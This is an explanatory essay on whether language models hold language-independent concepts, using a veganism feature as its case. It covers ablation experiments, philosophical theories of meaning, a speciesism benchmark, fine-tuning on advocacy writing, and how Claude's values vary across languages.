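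For each version, the researcher calculates how strongly the model prefers the animal-free answer:

$$G = \ln P(\text{canvas}) - \ln P(\text{leather})$$

The strength of the link is $G$ with the ethical reason minus $G$ with the medical one, which removes any general preference for canvas. If the link is close to zero before any intervention, the model doesn't make the connection, so there is nothing for a feature to explain. That could well happen with a model as small as Gemma-2-2B, and the researcher would then need a larger one.

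The next step is to ablate the candidate feature at every token and measure the link again. This test needs two comparisons. The first is with ablating random features that are active on the same prompts at similar strengths, since removing an inactive feature changes nothing. The second is with a simple direction learned only from English passages about veganism that don't appear in the test. The difference in averages is probably a better choice for this direction than an ordinary linear probe, which steered badly in AxBench, but trying both would take little extra work. The researcher should replace the activation along this direction with its average on neutral text, and compare the effect with that of changing random directions by the same amount.

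The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Strength of the link | English | Spanish | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Random features removed | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Veganism feature removed | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| English-trained direction neutralised | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Here the feature accounts for 60% of the link in English and half of it in Spanish, but only 17% in Korean. In the bottom row, a direction learned only from English removes 72% of the link in Korean. The model would therefore be using something that all three languages share, and the dictionary would have captured it badly. Without the bottom row, the 17% would suggest that the model handles Korean separately. If removing the feature had cut the link to 0.5 in all three languages, it would be fair to say that the model uses that one feature to connect the ideas.

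The same interventions should not change other answers. The researcher should include questions about what leather is made from, to detect general damage, and about whether Mina recycles or how she votes, to detect a stereotype. The researcher could also usefully run the test in reverse, by raising the feature in the medical version to its normal level in the ethical one. If the model then became more likely to answer that Mina would buy canvas, the feature would have changed the answer at an ordinary strength. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration didn't include such a test.

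If removing the feature has no effect, the researcher should remove related features together, such as those for vegan food, animal rights and avoiding things on principle, and compare the effect with that of removing random groups of the same size. If removing the related features has no effect either, and the simple direction also makes no difference, the model may make the connection in another layer. The researcher would have to repeat the test in several layers before concluding that the model answers without any such representation.

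## What do shared features imply about meaning inside a model?

Suppose the experiment with Mina's boots succeeds in a larger model. One feature responds to her ethical reason in English, Spanish and Korean, and without it the model no longer predicts that she will buy canvas. It would be tempting to conclude that the model knows what veganism means. People who accept the same experimental results still disagree about whether that follows, because there are at least three ways to read a shared feature:

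- The model has a concept of veganism that belongs to no particular language.
- The model has a useful summary of which words and topics occur together.
- The feature has no meaning on its own, and what matters is its role in inference, such as taking the model from "gave up eggs on principle" to "won't buy leather".

### A concept that belongs to no language

The experiment on opposites gives the best support for a language-independent concept, because features taken from an English prompt about "hot" also worked in French and Chinese prompts. If those features captured only English word patterns, there would be no obvious reason for them to work in other languages.

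Andrylie and colleagues relate their results to other researchers' account, in which early layers turn the words and grammar of one language into representations of meaning that don't depend on the language, middle layers process these, and late layers translate them back. Their widely shared features were mostly in early and middle layers, which fits this account reasonably well, although their method excluded features for subjects as rare as veganism.

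A feature that isn't tied to any one language may still not be neutral between languages, since researchers dispute whether the shared space leans towards English. It also isn't necessarily a concept. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that many of Claude 3 Sonnet's features may correspond to concepts, such as Rwanda, but adds that some don't clearly correspond to concepts in the philosophical sense.

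A concept may also lack a single direction. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) cites an experiment that found 800 directions at right angles to each other, each of which steered a model towards writing code. The result may come from a flaw in the method, or the model may represent some concepts in many ways.

### A summary of which words go together

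Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, give the best-known argument that a model can't learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which a speaker can use the expression $e$ to communicate the intent $i$. For example, someone who says "Open the window!" has a real window in mind. Text contains only the expressions, so they argue that a model trained only on text can't learn the relation, however large the training set.

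They illustrate this with two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually impersonates one of them. It handles small talk well. When the other person describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can still pass by replying with a compliment that has followed similar messages. But when she is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't give a useful answer because it has never connected the word "stick" with an actual stick.

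The bear example no longer holds as a prediction about behaviour, since a current model would give sensible advice, but it is harder to dismiss as a claim about reference. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) takes a similar view of its own findings. The models in that study can't perceive the quantities that their activations seem to represent, so the representations must come from patterns in text. At best, the structure of these representations matches that of the real quantities.

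One objection is that a feature tracks only vocabulary or topic. Experiments can refute this, and did so for the addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, but not yet for any veganism feature. A separate objection is that nothing connects the feature to the world. The addition result doesn't refute this one, because code is also text. Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems that learn from form alone, so it applies more directly to Gemma-2-2B than to a model that also accepts images.

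### A role in inference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that many words can't get their meaning from reference. There is no object to point to for "justice". Even the meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend on any particular object, since a country could print stamps on clear glass or make them larger than a house. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone delivers it. The meaning comes from links to payment, letters and delivery, so when credit cards appeared, everyone knew they could use them to buy stamps. Philosophers call this account of meaning conceptual role theory.

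Veganism fits the theory well. Someone who knows that vegans don't eat eggs but can't see why they would object to a leather sofa has only part of the concept.

Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn such roles from text because people's concepts produced the text, just as one can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which gravity produces. They treat what a model means by a word as an empirical question that has to be answered by examining how its internal states relate to each other. In their view, neither its architecture nor its training data can reveal the answer. Attribution graphs and interventions are attempts to examine these relations.

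The preeclampsia features in Claude 3.5 Haiku fit this reading well because details of the case activated them, and they in turn affected which question the model suggested.

It is less clear which connections count as part of the meaning. When Anthropic amplified a feature for opposition to abortion, Claude 3 Sonnet also gave more anti-immigration answers. If every connection counts, a stereotype about how vegans vote is part of the model's concept of veganism. To exclude such stereotypes, the theory needs a way to choose which connections count.

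The roles concepts play inside a model also can't settle what its words refer to. Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference matters for some concepts, as one part of a wider role. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* rejects the conceptual-role defence, arguing that models can't plausibly have the right kinds of intentions, though it grants that people can still learn true things from the outputs. This argument is about the words a model produces, so a veganism feature could play a role in inference even if the argument is right.

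### What makes an activation a representation?

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) avoids much of this dispute by proposing three criteria for when part of a model represents a property of its input.

The activations must carry information about the property. If $Z$ is whether a passage expresses veganism and $h$ is the activation vector, the information is

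$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ beforehand and $H(Z \mid h)$ is what remains once $h$ is known. If half the passages express veganism, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, and if 0.2 bits of uncertainty remain, the activations carry 0.8 bits. In practice, Harding counts this criterion as met if a probe can predict the property on new inputs. That is a low bar. As the study of numeric properties points out, under mild assumptions any information in a prompt is also in the model's activations for it.

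The model must also use the information. To test this, Harding would reduce the information that every plausible probe can extract, leave the rest of the vector alone, and see whether the model does worse at its task. Removing a single SAE feature is a weaker test.

Her remaining criterion is that the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. She imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. Ronge and colleagues' two-part definition doesn't include this criterion. A veganism feature might meet it if the feature activated on a story about an egg allergy, the model then predicted canvas boots, and turning the feature down corrected the prediction. The mistake would have to be occasional, though. If it happened with every allergy, it would be better to say that the feature represents avoiding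 animal products for any reason.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this criterion, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce success at a task. It also objects that Harding defines representation relative to a task, which makes the resulting claims less general. That is a real drawback, but the task-relative definition suits the evidence here, because a feature that a model uses to predict what Mina buys may do nothing when the model writes a recipe.

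### "Plant" on a menu and in a factory report

The word "plant" can mean a living thing or a factory. Its token has the same initial vector on a vegan menu and in a report on factory output. By the middle of the model, though, the word should have activated features for vegetables or diets on the menu and features for industry in the report.

The resulting vector is more specific than a dictionary sense. It can also reflect that the menu is expensive or that the factory is about to close. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented the same anniversary party differently depending on the state of the marriage.

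The model can't use later words to revise the vector for an earlier word. In "The plant closed in March", the features that identify "plant" as a factory rather than a living thing can only appear from "closed" onwards.

A harder case is "The plant processes 9,000 birds an hour." "Plant" means a factory here, but the sentence could come from a vegan leaflet or a company's annual report. A veganism feature should respond to the leaflet's argument, but not to the annual report just because "plant" often appears in "plant-based".

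Context can create a category. Piantadosi and Hill observe that "prime numbers or apples" seems an arbitrary grouping until you learn that these are topics of conversation with Wilma, a number theorist who grew up on an apple farm. Honey, silk and gelatine also seem unrelated until you know that vegans avoid them because they come from animals. A model might assemble such a grouping when it is relevant to a text, without having a permanent feature for it. The survey of representation engineering notes that many methods assume a concept has the same representation in every context, and that critics dispute this. A direction learned from one kind of text, such as menus, may therefore work poorly on another, such as essays.

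### Is veganism one concept across cultures?

Several older traditions overlap with veganism but differ in their reasons and rules. Jains traditionally avoid meat, fish and eggs out of non-violence towards all living things. Many drink milk. Stricter Jains also avoid root vegetables, because digging them up kills the plant and small creatures in the soil. Korean Buddhist temple cooking excludes meat out of compassion, and garlic and onions because they are traditionally believed to disturb meditation. Many Buddhists elsewhere eat meat. Vegans usually object to using animals, so they avoid milk and wool but not garlic.

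A feature that responded to all three could represent what they have in common, roughly the avoidance of animal foods on principle. But the model might instead have merged them into the category it knows best from English text. The feature's activation looks the same in both cases. What the model would serve each guest is more informative:

| Guest | Potatoes | Milk | Garlic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict vegan | Yes | No | Yes |
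| Strict Jain | No | Usually yes | No |
| Korean Buddhist monk | Yes | Practice varies | No |

If the model answers these questions correctly while the shared feature is active, it represents the differences elsewhere and the feature is a genuine abstraction. If it suggests a potato curry made with oat milk for the Jain guest, it has lost a real distinction, at least for this task. The researcher should ask in Hindi, Gujarati and Korean as well as English, because a model may answer more accurately about a practice in the languages of the people who follow it.

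On the conceptual-role reading, we don't need to decide whether these are one concept or three. They support some of the same inferences but not others, so they are similar to a degree. Piantadosi and Hill cite work that aligned the word vectors of different languages without knowing in advance which words matched, which suggests that words play broadly similar roles across languages. Even a good overall alignment could pair "vegan" with the broader Korean word 채식주의.

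### Representing a view without holding it

A speech against veganism requires the concept as much as a speech for it. "Veganism" is a concept, "it is wrong to use animals" is a proposition, and accepting that proposition is an attitude towards it. An active veganism feature is evidence of the concept at most. Harding similarly limits her account to what parts of a system represent about an input, leaving aside what the whole system might believe. The question about Mina's boots tests whether a model can infer what follows from her view. Learning the model's own answer would require asking it whether buying leather is wrong.

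In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models whether statements were speciesist, meaning that they discriminate based on species, and whether they were morally wrong. The benchmark has 1,003 statements that the researchers consider speciesist, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but judged only 34% to be morally wrong. The researchers conclude that the models recognise speciesism well enough but evaluate it differently from its critics.

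The gap is large, but the 86% is weaker evidence than it looks because the benchmark contains only statements that the researchers consider speciesist. A model that labeled every statement speciesist would score 100%, so the figure measures sensitivity but not specificity.

The moral judgments also varied with how the animal was used. The models condemned 49% of the statements about fur, 38% about hunting, 30% about leather and 28% about meat. Someone who objected to using animals at all would presumably condemn all four. Jotautaitė and colleagues note that the pattern fits Western norms, under which fur is more controversial than leather. So a model could connect leather and meat through a single veganism feature and still judge them by convention.

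Four of the models also continued sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. They approved or didn't object in 59.4% of cases when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, and refused in 95% when it was a cat, dog or dolphin. Cultures differ on which animals count as farm animals, and the benchmark covers only English statements and Western attitudes.

Other tests in the study gave different results. On a questionnaire about attitudes to animals, most models were less speciesist than the average American participant. But when they had to choose which of two sinking boats to rescue, they nearly always saved one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs. These results are hard to summarise as a single view that the models hold. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and later ones may answer differently.

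### How advocacy writing shifts the answers

Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, tested whether the style of writing about animals changes a model's stance. They gave two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, a little extra training on 100 short passages at a time. The passages either had or lacked one trait, such as moral vocabulary. (They call these traits "linguistic features", but they are properties of the writing and have nothing to do with SAE features.)

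The models then chose between two answers to each of 50 questions. Both answers acknowledged the animals' welfare, in almost the same vocabulary, but only one gave it priority. The preference score is the difference in average log-probability per token:

$$S = \overline{\ln p}_{\,\text{pro-animal}} - \overline{\ln p}_{\,\text{other}}$$

The table shows how much higher $S$ was after training on passages with a trait than after training on passages without it.

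| Trait of the writing | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Nine of the ten traits had a significant effect on Llama, and six did on Mistral. Brazilek and Dunn advise advocates to assert a position rather than describe a scene. But both models already preferred the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 questions before training, and most of the training weakened Llama's preference. Its score fell from 0.774 to 0.688 after passages that expressed certainty and to 0.496 after tentative ones, so here assertive writing weakened the preference less than tentative writing did.

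Style may explain some of the effect. The researchers acknowledge that the pro-animal answers tend to use plainer statements and the others more concessions, so training on confident sentences could favour the pro-animal answers whatever those sentences are about. Oddly, certainty made almost no difference to Mistral, while hedging, nearly its opposite, made a clear one. The result for moral vocabulary is harder to explain by style.

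An earlier version of the experiment measured how well the models predicted text about animal welfare. The apparent effects of moral vocabulary and hedging nearly disappeared once the passages shared the same vocabulary. The models had learned the words used in advocacy but not the stance, and a veganism feature could have the same limitation.

Neither study examined the models' internals. A veganism feature could respond to the same texts before and after such training even though the model's preferences had changed, so a researcher who looked only at the feature would report no difference.

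### The same concept, a different answer

A model's answers can vary with the language of the conversation, even with no change in training. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, split evenly across three models and 20 languages. Claude labelled which of 339 values appeared in each conversation, and the researchers reduced these values to four scales, one of which runs from warmth to rigour.

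Claude leaned furthest towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it offered more encouragement and humour, and furthest towards rigour in English and Russian, where it made more corrections and asked for more evidence. The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. They suggest that someone who asks for feedback on a business plan in Hindi may come away with a different impression of the plan's quality from someone who asks in Russian.

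Anthropic doesn't know the cause. Training may work better in languages with more data, or a language's data may contain more of one kind of writing, such as professional documents. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that the four scales capture only about 15% of the variation that remains after the controls. It adds that Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, and that Anthropic couldn't fully rule out language bias in them.

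Shared features don't guarantee the same answers. If a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker each ask whether to give up leather, their questions could activate the same veganism feature to the same degree, but one might get encouragement while the other is asked to justify the decision. The study doesn't show that Claude is more sympathetic to vegans in one language than another, because it measures the values in Claude's replies and doesn't test its position on any particular issue.
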